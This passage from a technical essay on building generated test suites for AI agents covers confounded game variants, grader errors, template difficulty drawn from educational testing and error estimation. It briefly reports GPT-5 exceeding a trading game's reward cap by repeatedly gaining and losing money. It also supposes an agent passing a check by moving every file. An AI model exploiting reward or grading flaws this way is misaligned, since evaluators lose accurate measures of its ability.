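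To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took three games and reversed only what the agent saw, leaving the rules alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell by 68.8%. In one game, where the symbols for walls and open floor were swapped, the model worked out the swap from its own moves but still never reached the treasure. So reversal made these three games harder, at least for this model. Zhang and colleagues infer that the generator had built the eight reversed games more simply in other respects. The code for those eight games was somewhat shorter, at 414 lines on average against 469, though length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

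Chance may also have played a part, because eight games is a small sample. On the reversed games, o3's scores ranged from 7% to 100%. Replacing one game it scored 100% on with another it scored 7% on would lower its average for the group by almost 12 points, twice the gap that needs explaining. Whatever the causes, the generator had produced a confound, because the reversed and ordinary games differed in more than their meanings. Anyone who looked only at the averages might have concluded that models cope well with misleading words. The three-game experiment avoids this problem by comparing each game with a reversed copy of itself, which was possible only because the code kept the rules separate from the display.

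A grader's reference value can be wrong when it does not come from the rules of the task. In a trading game from AutoEnv, GPT-5 scored 138.8% of the estimated maximum reward. A separate program had based that estimate on the net profit an agent could make, but the game rewarded every gain and did not subtract later losses, so an agent could collect extra reward by repeatedly gaining and losing money. Capping that score at 100% would lower GPT-5's average over all 36 games by about one point.

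### Grading when the answer changes

Evaluators can write the answer key for a fixed test by hand, but a generated test needs a new key for every instance. How the generator supplies that key depends on what the agent has to produce.

If the agent reports a single total, the grader can compare it with the computed answer. It should accept harmless differences in format, such as "18342.5" for "18,342.50". If the agent has to do something, such as move every unpaid invoice into a "Reminders" folder, the grader can check the final state of the files against the generator's list of unpaid invoices. It must also check that the agent left everything else in place, or an agent could pass by moving every file.

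Both methods can fail agents that did the job. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task and the grader rejected its work, and in the other 7 the task was broken. WebArena, which checks answers, web addresses and page contents, wrongly rejected the agent's work in 5 of its 23 reviewed failures. OSWorld, which checks the final state of a computer, did so in 8 of 57. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business database, had no wrong verdicts among its 24.

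The sample is small, so it is weak evidence that checking records is the safest choice. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, 24 cases would still include no errors about 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so the audit does not show how often each grader passes bad work.

Written reports are harder to grade because no single text is correct when, for example, the agent has to explain to a finance director which clients owe money and why. Evaluators usually have a person or a language model grade the report with a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or not. But a rubric written for particular clients and amounts is out of date as soon as the generator makes a new tree.

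A metarubric solves this by turning the rubric into a template as well. One criterion might read "Does the report say that {client} owes {amount}?" The generator fills in the braces from the same table it used to write the invoices, once for each client who owes money. For one tree, the judge would see "Does the report say that Harlow Ltd owes 2,150.00?" Each criterion has a weight, so the agent can earn partial credit, and the evaluators can see whether it tends to miss invoices or misread the policy. They can publish the template without giving away any answers. Criteria with no blanks, such as "Does the report explain which rule it applied?", stay the same in every tree, and an agent could learn to satisfy those by rote.

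A language model that applies the rubric can make mistakes, so it helps to limit how much of the score depends on it. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1,040 environments in which agents handle email, calendars and similar services. Their grader uses the agent's output, the files it created and the server's log of its actions, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent. A language model can decide at most 55% of the score. At that cap, fixed checks decide only 45%, contrary to the paper's claim that they decide most of every score.

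Exact answers, state checks and metarubrics all rely on the generator's variables, so one bug can spoil both the task and its grading. Suppose that under the policy an invoice counts as unpaid from the thirtieth day after its due date, but the generator counts it only from the thirty-first. In a tree with a 250.00 invoice on exactly its thirtieth day, the right total is 18,342.50 but the answer key has 18,092.50, so an agent that follows the policy fails. The metarubric contains the same mistake, so its agreement with the answer key doesn't show that the key is right. Trees without a thirty-day invoice work normally, so the evaluators may notice only a slightly low average.

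The independent solver can catch this kind of bug, but only if its programmer works from the policy document rather than the generator's code. As another check, a person can solve a few trees by hand, especially trees with invoices right at the thirty-day limit. Once the evaluators have fixed the bug, they can use the recorded seeds and settings to rebuild the affected trees and correct the key. If the agents' answers are still on file, the evaluators can regrade them without rerunning the agents.

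## Making the variants equally hard

A generator can give every invoice tree a correct answer key and still make some trees harder than others. Part of an agent's score then depends on which seeds the evaluators drew. Giving every agent the same seeds makes a single round of testing fairer, but it doesn't help evaluators compare this year's models with next year's if they draw new seeds each year. Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because candidates who sit different versions of an exam compete for the same places.

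### Strong and weak theory

*A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two ways to control difficulty. In the first, called strong theory, testers predict how hard an instance will be from a model of how people solve it. For example, researchers have generated puzzles about rotated objects and estimated their difficulty from what psychologists know about mental rotation. With a strong theory of the invoice test, testers might predict how much each extra file format and each exception in the payment policy lowers the pass rate. The generator could then produce trees of any chosen difficulty. Strong theory works best for narrow tasks, because few broad tasks have a good enough theory.

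Under weak theory, testers start with a question whose difficulty they know from past results. They change only details that don't seem to affect difficulty, and assume that every new instance is as hard as the original. The invoice evaluators could take a tree that 60% of agents pass, change the names and amounts, and expect 60% to pass the new tree. Weak theory doesn't require an explanation of how anyone solves the task, so testers can apply it almost anywhere, but someone has to check the assumption.

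Testers use the term "radical" for a feature that changes the difficulty and "incidental" for one that doesn't. Under either approach, mistakes tend to come from treating a radical as an incidental.

### What unequal instances do to a score

An item response curve shows how likely people are to answer a question correctly at each level of ability. A common version has three parameters:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

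θ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b sets where the curve rises: if nobody can guess the answer, half of the test-takers with ability b get the question right. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of someone with very little ability. It is about 0.25 for a question with four options and practically zero for an exact invoice total.

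Suppose a template produces easy trees (b = −1) and hard trees (b = 1) in equal numbers, with a = 2 and c = 0 for both. The table compares this template with one whose trees all have b = 0.

| Agent's ability | Pass rate on easy trees | Pass rate on hard trees | Average of the two | Pass rate if every tree has b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
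| 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |

The averaged curve is flatter. With equally hard trees, the strongest agent's pass rate is 76 percentage points above the weakest agent's, but with the mixture the gap is 48 points. A pass on the mixed template is weaker evidence of ability because the agent may have drawn an easy tree, so the evaluators need more trees to tell the two agents apart.

Evaluators could adjust for the easy trees if they knew which ones they were, but they often have only a single estimate for the whole template. Bejar and colleagues therefore average the curves of all the instances a template might produce, fit the closest three-parameter curve to the result, and use it to score every instance. This keeps testers from claiming more precision than they have, though the instances still differ in difficulty.

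### The GRE trial

Bejar and colleagues applied weak theory to the quantitative section of the GRE, a US admissions exam for graduate school. One of their templates came from a question about a map on which 1 centimeter represents 30 kilometers. Quantity A is the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometers apart, and quantity B is 60 centimeters. The test-taker decides which is larger. The map distance is 2,000 / 30 = 66.7 centimeters, so quantity A is larger.

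In the template, the scale can be 30, 60 or 90, the distance can be 2,000 or 4,000, and the units can be metric or inches and miles, which makes 12 instances. The program computes B by dividing the distance by the scale and rounding down to a multiple of 10. This preserves the reasoning but makes A the larger quantity every time, so anyone who remembers the answer to one instance can answer the other 11 without arithmetic.

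The instances may not be equally hard, either. For five of the six combinations of scale and distance, A is 11% larger than B. For the sixth, a distance of 4,000 and a scale of 30, A is less than 3% larger (133.3 against 130), so a rough estimate is more likely to give the wrong answer.

Bejar and colleagues turned 147 of the 408 questions in an existing pool into templates, choosing those that test-takers were most likely to see. Experienced test developers wrote out sample instances of each template and rejected any template whose instances were too alike or seemed to differ much in difficulty.

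They then simulated an adaptive test, which chooses each question to suit the test-taker's estimated ability. Each simulated person answered 28 questions. When a question came from a template, the program drew an instance with its own difficulty, discrimination and guessing values and used these values to simulate the person's answer. It then scored the answer with the template's averaged curve. They tried three amounts of variation between instances, with standard deviations in difficulty of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58 on the ability scale.

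The ability estimates were unbiased in every condition. The smallest variation barely reduced precision, but the other two reduced it noticeably, especially for people of middling ability. Bejar and colleagues suggest that a slightly longer test could make up for the loss.

The simulation showed no bias, but it drew each instance's difficulty from a range centered on the original question, so instances that were too easy and too hard tended to cancel out. If a real generator makes instances harder than the original on average, scores will fall, and a longer test will not correct them. The researchers also had no data on generated questions, so they based the amounts of variation on repeated estimates for the same unchanged questions. Even their "worst case" may understate the variation produced by a badly designed template.

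Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, also found in simulations that ignoring differences between instances had little effect on estimates of people's ability but biased the estimates for the questions. Some unevenness may therefore be acceptable when evaluators only want to rank agents, but it may mislead them if they want to learn what makes a task hard.

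Bejar and colleagues also recruited students who had already taken the GRE and gave them an adaptive test in which 14 to 21 of the 28 questions came from templates. For the 243 people with complete data, the new scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the earlier GRE scores, about as high as when people retake the GRE. But the average score was 693 on the new test, compared with 718 on the GRE.

A high correlation does not prove equal difficulty, because it measures whether people keep their relative positions. If the generated questions had lowered every score by 100 points, the correlation would still have been 0.87. Differences in difficulty between instances also partly cancel out over a whole test, so total scores can correlate well even when some instances of a template are much harder than others.

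Bejar and colleagues attribute the 25-point drop to lower motivation and to regression to the mean. The volunteers' GRE scores were far above the usual average of 565, and people with unusually high scores tend to do a little worse the next time. Both explanations are plausible, but no comparison group took a test of only original questions under the same conditions, so the generated questions may also have been harder.

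A second experiment compared instances more directly. The researchers made three fixed tests from the same 20 templates and randomly assigned 277 people to them. Question difficulty correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between tests. These figures have the same weakness. The templates ranged from easy to hard, so a high correlation mainly shows that the easy templates stayed easy.

The mean difficulty was −0.65 on one test and −0.52 on the other two, where a lower number means an easier test. The gap of 0.13 is small compared with the standard deviation among the questions on each test, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.47. People also took similar amounts of time on different instances of the same template. For these 20 carefully reviewed templates, weak theory seems to have worked well.

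### Less favorable results

Other attempts at weak theory have had mixed results. Fu, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation*, tried out three instances from each of 23 templates for a large-scale assessment. Nine templates produced isomorphic instances, five needed minor revisions, and nine needed major ones. Some of the nine successful templates could still produce instances of unequal difficulty, because three instances is a small sample. If one instance in ten has a serious flaw, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three will have it.

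Evidence from university courses is more encouraging. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than 300 generators from four science and engineering classes. In most cases, the random values had no significant effect on difficulty. Parameters with fewer than ten possible values were more likely to affect difficulty than those with a large range, because a small set of values sometimes represents different setups, such as an upward force and a downward force. When the data showed that a generator's versions differed in difficulty, the cause was usually easy to see. But a non-significant result can also mean that too few students saw each version to reveal a difference.

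Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, found larger differences in medicine. They made four versions of each of 50 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 2,218 final-year students at 12 UK medical schools. The researchers removed four questions, three because a version had more than one correct answer. For 21 of the remaining 46, the share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions. The researchers found a likely reason for 14 of the 21, often a small detail that made the patient look less like a textbook case.

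| Condition | Easier versions | Harder versions | Likely effect on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed gallbladder | Pain in the upper right of the abdomen | Pain in the upper middle, with slightly higher levels of the enzyme amylase | More of them diagnosed an inflamed pancreas |
| Chronic lung disease | The patient's weight is steady | The patient has lost 2 kg | More of them ordered a scan suited to suspected cancer |
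| Kidney stones | Pain runs from "loin to groin" | Another description of the pain | Fewer of them recognized the condition |

These numbers probably overstate how uneven the questions were. Each school used only one version, so some versions may have gone to better students. The average scores on the four versions were 61%, 59%, 65% and 55%, and differences between schools could explain part or all of that range. If the students who took the third version were 10 points better than those who took the fourth, a typical question would show a 10-point gap even if its versions were equally hard. Differences between schools are less likely to fully explain the kidney-stone question, where the share of correct answers ranged from 30% to 60%.

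Expert judgment would have missed most of the 21 uneven questions. A separate nine-person panel for each version of the test estimated how a barely competent student would do on each question. The panels' estimates differed by at least 10 points on only eight of the 21. No panel saw more than one version of a question, so experts who compare versions side by side might do better.

In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tried an approach closer to strong theory. They built 48 templates for picture-based mathematics questions, generated 612 instances, and tested them in Luxembourg's national school assessment, which covered 35,058 pupils in Grades 1, 3 and 5. For each template, they listed the features they expected to affect difficulty. For example, when children sort objects by size, the researchers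 expected sorting from largest to smallest to be harder than the reverse. They expected other features, such as the type of object, to make no difference.

They counted an instance as explained if it could share a single difficulty value with other instances that had the same features. By that standard, their models explained 80% of the instances about numbers and 54% of those about shapes. The paper's higher figures, 82% and 65%, are averages of the percentages for each template. Both sets of figures may overstate how well the models would explain new instances, because the researchers added some features after looking at the pupils' answers and then used the same answers to judge the models.

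The context shown in the pictures often affected difficulty too. Among number templates that varied the context, it affected difficulty in six of seven in Grade 1, seven of eight in Grade 3, and two of eight in Grade 5. In eight number templates and eight shape templates, some contexts also put pupils either with or without a migration background at a disadvantage. Sonnleitner and colleagues looked for a common theme among these contexts but found none, so test designers may be unable to recognize a harmful context in advance.

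Changing surface details can change how hard a variant is. In the invoice test, a client called "Paid Ltd" could mislead an agent that searches the files for the word "paid", although the client's name is supposed to be incidental.

### Whether human difficulty carries over to AI systems

A radical for one group of test-takers can be an incidental for another. Carrying a digit in addition made problems harder in Grade 3 of the Luxembourg study but had no significant effect in Grade 5, probably because the older children had practiced it more. Radicals are likely to differ more between people and AI systems than between these two grades.

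In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate sets of physics problems, with Python code to choose the numbers and check the solutions. The problems in a set required the same concepts but had different stories and numbers. In a course with more than 220 students, each exam question came at random from one of these sets. In 15 of the 20 sets used, the problems did not differ significantly in difficulty.

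This result is weaker than it looks because only 5 to 20 students answered each problem. With ten students per problem and an average success rate of 71%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points in the measured success rates. The observed average was 15 points. The data are therefore consistent with problems of nearly equal difficulty, but also with sizable differences.

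The researchers then gave 20 sets to 17 open language models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. For the 13 sets that students had also taken, they compared how hard each problem was for the models and for the students. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.11. With so few students per problem, low correlations were likely even if models and students struggled with the same problems. Five of the 13 sets also included images, which the models could not see. The study therefore gives little reason to assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for models, but it doesn't rule this out.

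Some individual problems did cause trouble for both. In one, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 m/s coasts for 5 meters through water with a constant drag of 150 newtons, then hits an elastic net that stops it over another 2 meters. The boat is still in the water while the net stretches, so the drag continues and the net's stiffness is 37.5 newtons per meter. Ignoring the drag over the last 2 meters gives 187.5, five times the correct value. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B overlooked this drag, and the problem was also one of those students did worst on.

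In another problem, a stunt performer falls 15 meters onto a mat, but the text doesn't say whether the height is measured from the mat or from the ground. Many models got it wrong. The students did about as well on it as on the others, perhaps because some asked about the height during the exam and the instructor clarified it for the whole class. Running a few models on a draft template can therefore reveal unclear wording, even when the models' scores predict people's performance poorly.

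Asking a language model how hard a question is can work less well than training a smaller model on labeled questions. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, each labeled easy, medium or hard. The best prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a measure of agreement with those labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on some of the questions, scored 0.625.

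More capable models tended to underestimate the difficulty. GPT-5 rated 57% of the hard questions as easy and the other 43% as medium, and GPT-5.4 recognized only about 5% of them as hard. A model that can easily answer a question may not recognize that many students get it wrong. In a related experiment, telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43, which is still unreliable. The same weakness could mislead evaluators who ask a strong model to write tasks of a set difficulty for weaker agents.

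Evaluators of AI agents can measure difficulty on agents directly, so they don't need to rely on human results or anyone's opinion. They can also restart an agent with no memory of earlier runs, whereas a person who has solved one version of a question may find the next one easier. The same agent can attempt every instance many times, which avoids the problem educational testers have when different schools take different versions.

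### Piloting a template

Before using a template in a test, the evaluators should pilot several of its instances. A small sample drawn entirely at random can miss a rare but important setting. Given Chen and colleagues' finding, the pilot should cover every value of any parameter that has only a few, such as the file format, and sample the other parameters across their whole range.

The agents in the pilot should differ in ability and come from more than one developer. An agent that passes every tree or fails every tree gives no information about which trees are harder. Two trees can also be equally hard for one agent but not for another, for example if only one of the agents handles spreadsheets well.

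Next, the evaluators estimate how much of the variation in pass rates reflects real differences between trees. Suppose an agent attempts eight invoice trees 50 times each, with these results:

| Tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 82% | 74% | 66% | 78% | 42% | 70% | 38% | 74% |

The standard deviation of the pass rates is 16.5 points. With 50 runs per tree, luck alone would produce about 6.4 points. Variances add, so the remaining spread is √(16.5² − 6.4²), or about 15 points. A tree one standard deviation harder than average would lower this agent's chance of passing by about 15 points. This is a rough estimate because there are only eight trees. Sinharay and Johnson (2005), in *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, describe quick checks and a more rigorous statistical test for this purpose.

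The acceptable spread depends on how the test is used. Bejar and colleagues note that a practice test can tolerate more spread than an exam with serious consequences. For the invoice test, 15 points might be acceptable if each score is an average over many trees, but not if a company's permission to deploy an agent depends on a single tree.

When the spread is too large, the evaluators should look for what the hard trees have in common. Suppose trees 5 and 7 are the only ones with credit notes, which reduce what a client owes, and the agent often adds these amounts instead of subtracting them. The other six trees have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, no more than luck would produce. The evaluators then have four options:

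- Repair the template by removing credit notes. This makes sense if they appeared by accident and have nothing to do with the construct.
- Split it into two templates, one with credit notes and one without, and use a fixed number of trees from each in every test. The trees still differ in difficulty, but every version of the test has the same mix.
- Drop the template. This is the best choice if nobody can explain the spread, as happened with seven of the 21 uneven medical questions.
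- Model the difficulty by estimating how much each feature changes the pass rate, and take this into account when choosing trees or scoring agents. This keeps the most variety but needs the most data, and new trees have to confirm the estimates.

Removing every difficult feature would make the trees equally hard, but the test would cover less. If real clients receive credit notes, the test should show whether an agent can handle them, so splitting the template is better than repairing it.

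After any change, the evaluators should pilot fresh instances, because a template adjusted to fit eight trees may still produce trees of uneven difficulty. A generator's average difficulty can be fairly stable: Chen, West and Zilles (2019) report in *Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams* that success rates for a few hundred generators on university exams were on average within 5% of a figure taken from students' earlier practice. But that result applies to whole generators rather than individual instances, and to students in the same courses. AI agents change more from year to year, and a new model may handle credit notes easily but fail at something that no earlier agent found hard. The evaluators should therefore repeat at least part of the pilot when they test a new generation of models.

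## Choosing how many templates, instances and runs

Suppose the evaluators want to make a claim about office record-keeping in general, not only about unpaid invoices. They write more templates, covering expense claims, stock counts, staff rotas and so on, and pilot each one. Their budget covers 1,000 episodes per model, where an episode is one attempt by the agent at one instance. They could use 20 templates with 50 instances each or 200 templates with five instances each, or they could spend part of the budget on repeated runs of the same instances. The computing cost is the same, but using 200 templates can give a score nearly three times as precise as using 20.

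### What makes two versions equivalent

Every new set of seeds produces a new version of the test. Testing specialists define equivalence between versions in several ways. Most of these definitions refer to the true score, which is an agent's long-run average score.

| Relationship | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly parallel | Every agent has the same true score and the same error variance on both versions | An agent averages 60% on both, with equal spread between attempts |
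| Tau-equivalent | True scores are the same, but error variances may differ | An agent averages 60% on both, but its scores vary more on the shorter one |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | True scores differ by a constant | Every agent averages 5 points less on the second version |
| Congeneric | True scores lie on a straight line | An agent's second true score is always 10 points plus 0.8 times its first |
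| Randomly parallel | Both versions are random samples from one pool of tasks | One version is harder by chance |

If agents' true scores on two versions differ by a constant or fall on a straight line, evaluators can measure the relationship and convert scores from one version to the other. Randomly parallel versions may have no such fixed relationship, because a version that happens to contain many spreadsheets will raise the scores of agents that are good with them but not those of other agents.

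A generator can ensure only that test versions are randomly parallel, meaning that they are drawn from the same pool. Showing that two versions are equally hard requires data. Lord (1964), in *Nominally and Rigorously Parallel Test Forms*, argued that interchangeable versions are never strictly parallel in practice, however hard testers try to make them so, and that they need a different standard error from the classical one.

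Even the weaker promise applies only to what the generator draws at random, which is the seeds. People write the templates, and they may choose the ones that are easiest to program. Brennan and Kane, in a 1977 passage quoted by Caveon, wrote that testers should define the pool well enough for random sampling from it to make sense. The evaluators could list the record-keeping tasks in a set of job descriptions, draw tasks from the list at random, and write a template for each. Without a step like this, they are only assuming that the templates are a random sample of office work.

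### Where the error comes from

Classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, splits error by source. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, describes two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A decision study then uses those estimates to calculate the error for any planned test. In Brennan's invented writing test, people's relative performance depended much more on the essay question (a variance of 0.15) than on the rater (0.04), so adding a question would reduce error more than adding a rater.

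For a generated test, the result of one episode, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, is the sum of six parts:

- the model's long-run average over the whole pool
- the template effect: how much easier this template is than average for all models
- the model-by-template effect: how much better this model does on the template than its overall ability and the template's difficulty would predict
- the instance effect: how much easier this instance is than others from its template
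- the model-by-instance effect: how much better this model does on the instance than the other effects would predict
- the run effect: luck on this attempt

The five effects average zero, and each has a variance, called a variance component. The mean of n independent values has 1/n of the variance of a single value. With T templates, the average template effect therefore has 1/T of the template variance, and the same goes for the model-by-template effect. There are I instances per template, or T × I in total, and R runs of each, or T × I × R episodes. Because the effects are independent, their variances add:

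Error variance = (template + model-by-template) / T + (instance + model-by-instance) / (T × I) + run / (T × I × R)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More templates reduce every term, more instances reduce only the last two, and more runs reduce only the last.

Suppose the five components are 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, in the order of the formula. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a single result when an agent passes 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Each plan in the table uses 1,000 episodes.

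| Templates | Instances per template | Runs per instance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 8.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 points |

With 20 templates and 50 instances each, the variance is 0.09/20 + 0.05/1,000 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.00465, and its square root gives an error of 0.068, or 6.8 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the template term, so even unlimited instances would only reduce the error to 6.7 points.

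Many evaluators instead use the binomial formula, which gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, for all four plans. That is right only if the 1,000 results are independent, as they are when every episode has its own template. With 20 templates, the binomial formula makes the score look more than four times as precise as it is.

The right standard error also depends on the claim. If the evaluators claim only that an agent passes 60% of the tasks these 20 templates produce, differences between templates are part of what the score describes, so the template terms drop out. The standard error is then √(0.05/1,000 + 0.10/1,000), or 1.2 points. This narrow claim is legitimate, but its standard error doesn't apply to a claim about office work in general. If the evaluators used only the invoice template, the broader claim would have a standard error of at least 30 points (√0.09),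 however many trees they ran.

### What real tests show

The template share in this example is close to that of a real generated test. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates in 15 languages and drew 20 instances from each. A model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points, and the templates accounted for 93% of the error variance. The invented components would give 92% for a test of that size.

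Going from five instances per template to ten reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from ten to 20 reduced it by another 3%. Adding more instances could have reduced it by at most 3.4% more. Halving the error would have taken about 400 templates. The instances were still useful, because the 100 original problems without any variation had a standard error of 3.35 points, and it would take about 213 such problems to match the generated test's standard error.

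Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that their generator varied only names, values and surface context. If it had also varied the structure of the problems, more of the variation would have been between instances, and extra instances would have been more useful. *EngTrace* (2025), a generated engineering test with 150 templates and 15 instances of each, shows how much templates can differ in structural variety. The instances require at least two different lines of reasoning in 92 templates and only one in the other 58. The test also contains 61 pairs of near-duplicates, with the same wording and every number within 5% of its counterpart, so running both members of a pair is not much different from running one of them twice.

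The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks whose questions come in groups, as the instances in a generated test are grouped by template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the usual formula.

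### Dividing the budget

If a fresh instance takes no more resources to run than an old one, running it is at least as useful as repeating the old one, because it averages out differences between instances as well as luck. The evaluators still need some repeated runs in the pilot to estimate the variance components. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single run cannot separate luck from a model's particular trouble with a task. The pilot also needs at least two models on the same instances, because otherwise the evaluators cannot distinguish template effects from model-by-template effects.

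Estimating the template variance also requires many templates. With 20, the estimate is typically off by about a third. *DERELAB* (2026), a generated reasoning test, ran eight models on 20 seeds with 30 conversations per seed. This thoroughly checks variation between seeds, but the test used only two configurations, too few to estimate how much scores vary between configurations.

The best number of instances per template depends on how much a template costs compared with an episode. Suppose writing and piloting a template costs as much as running 100 episodes, the variance between templates is 0.09, and the variance within a template is 0.15 (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10). For a fixed total cost, the error is smallest with √(100 × 0.15 / 0.09), or about 13, instances per template. If a template costs only as much as four episodes, the best number is between two and three.

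Repeated runs make more sense when the instances are fixed or expensive to set up. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second run per question then cuts the error variance by a third, and more runs can cut it by at most two-thirds. Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the behavior evaluators want to measure and can also increase the variation between questions, threefold in another of Miller's examples.

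Some errors do not shrink as evaluators add templates. If a language model grades written reports and gives higher scores to one agent's style, it will do so in every report, and only additional judges can average this out, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the temperature and the scoring method in a similar way. Evaluators who must choose one setting should report how the results change under the alternatives.

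### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, anything that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between their scores. The template effect cancels if they share templates, and the instance effect also cancels if they share seeds, which give them the same instances. The two interaction effects and luck remain, and their variance counts twice because each model has its own. The table gives the standard error of the difference with 1,000 episodes per model.

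| What the two models share | Effects that cancel | 20 templates × 50 instances | 200 templates × 5 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 9.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Templates | Template | 5.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Templates and seeds | Template and instance | 5.7 points | 2.4 points |

Sharing templates helps a lot. Sharing seeds makes almost no difference here because the instance effects already average out over 1,000 instances, but it matters more in a small test. With only the invoice template, ten trees and 20 runs per tree, the standard error for a claim about that template is 8.4 points with shared seeds and 10.5 with separate ones.

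Evaluators should share seeds across all models tested in the same round, since this takes no extra work. The trees generated from last year's seeds may have leaked, so it is safer to draw new seeds and rerun last year's models alongside the new ones.

Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that chance variation in individual answers usually contributes more to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if they are tested on separate questions with one answer per question. Testing both on the same questions and averaging many answers per question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

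This is compatible with the finding that templates dominate the error, because the two studies measured different things. Enevoldsen and colleagues measured the error in a single score, which depends partly on how difficult the templates are. Wang measured the error in differences between scores, where shared difficulty cancels out, and did not correct for groups of related questions. With 20 templates, repeated runs would not reduce the model-by-template effect, which alone accounts for 5.5 of the 5.7 points.

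Standard software can miss this effect. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) proposes a statistical model with terms for questions and groups of questions, but none for a language model being unusually good or bad at one group. For the plan with 20 templates, it would give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between two language models, instead of 5.7. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the difference between the two models on each template and treating those 20 differences as the data. They can also use software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole groups of related results instead of individual ones.

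When many models are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19% of the time, although each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%. In real data on six models of similar ability, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

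### Rankings, levels and pass marks

A ranking depends only on the differences between models, so it can be reliable even when the scores are not. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' data, ten randomly chosen templates put the models in nearly the same order as all 100 (a rank correlation of 0.96), although the standard error of a single score was 7.3 points. The models varied widely in size, which made them easier to rank. The six models in Mandujano Reyes's comparison scored within about five points of one another, and even 1,497 questions were not enough to establish their order.

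Rankings are less stable when models have different strengths. In an assessment of people described in *Generalizability theory and example*, the person-by-task variance (0.493) was larger than the variance between people (0.298). AI models can differ in the same way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks, using four kinds of supporting software. The model-by-benchmark effect made up about 59% of the random variance, so the order of the models depended heavily on the benchmark. That percentage is imprecise because the study included so few models and benchmarks.

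Researchers often summarize such an analysis with a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between test-takers. The coefficient rises if they add a few very weak models, even though no score has become more precise. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, therefore advises reporting the error variances alongside the coefficient.

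The full error, including the template effect, applies to any statement about an agent's level, such as "it passes 60% of record-keeping tasks", and to any decision based on a pass mark. Suppose a company deploys only agents that score at least 65%, and an agent's long-run average is 60%. With 20 templates and 50 instances of each, the agent has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. With 200 templates and five instances of each, the chance is about 2%. The binomial formula underestimates both chances, giving less than 0.1% in each case.

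To be about 95% sure that an agent's long-run average is at least 65%, the company would have to require a score of roughly 76% with 20 templates, or 69% with 200. These thresholds are approximate because the error depends on the agent's long-run average. The variance of a single result is 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05) for an agent that passes 95% of the time, but 0.24 (0.60 × 0.40) for one that passes 60%. *Generalizability Theory for Randomly Parallel Testing* (Lee, Kim and Shin, 2026) gives a framework for estimating the error separately at each score level when test-takers receive different generated questions.

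### Keeping versions comparable

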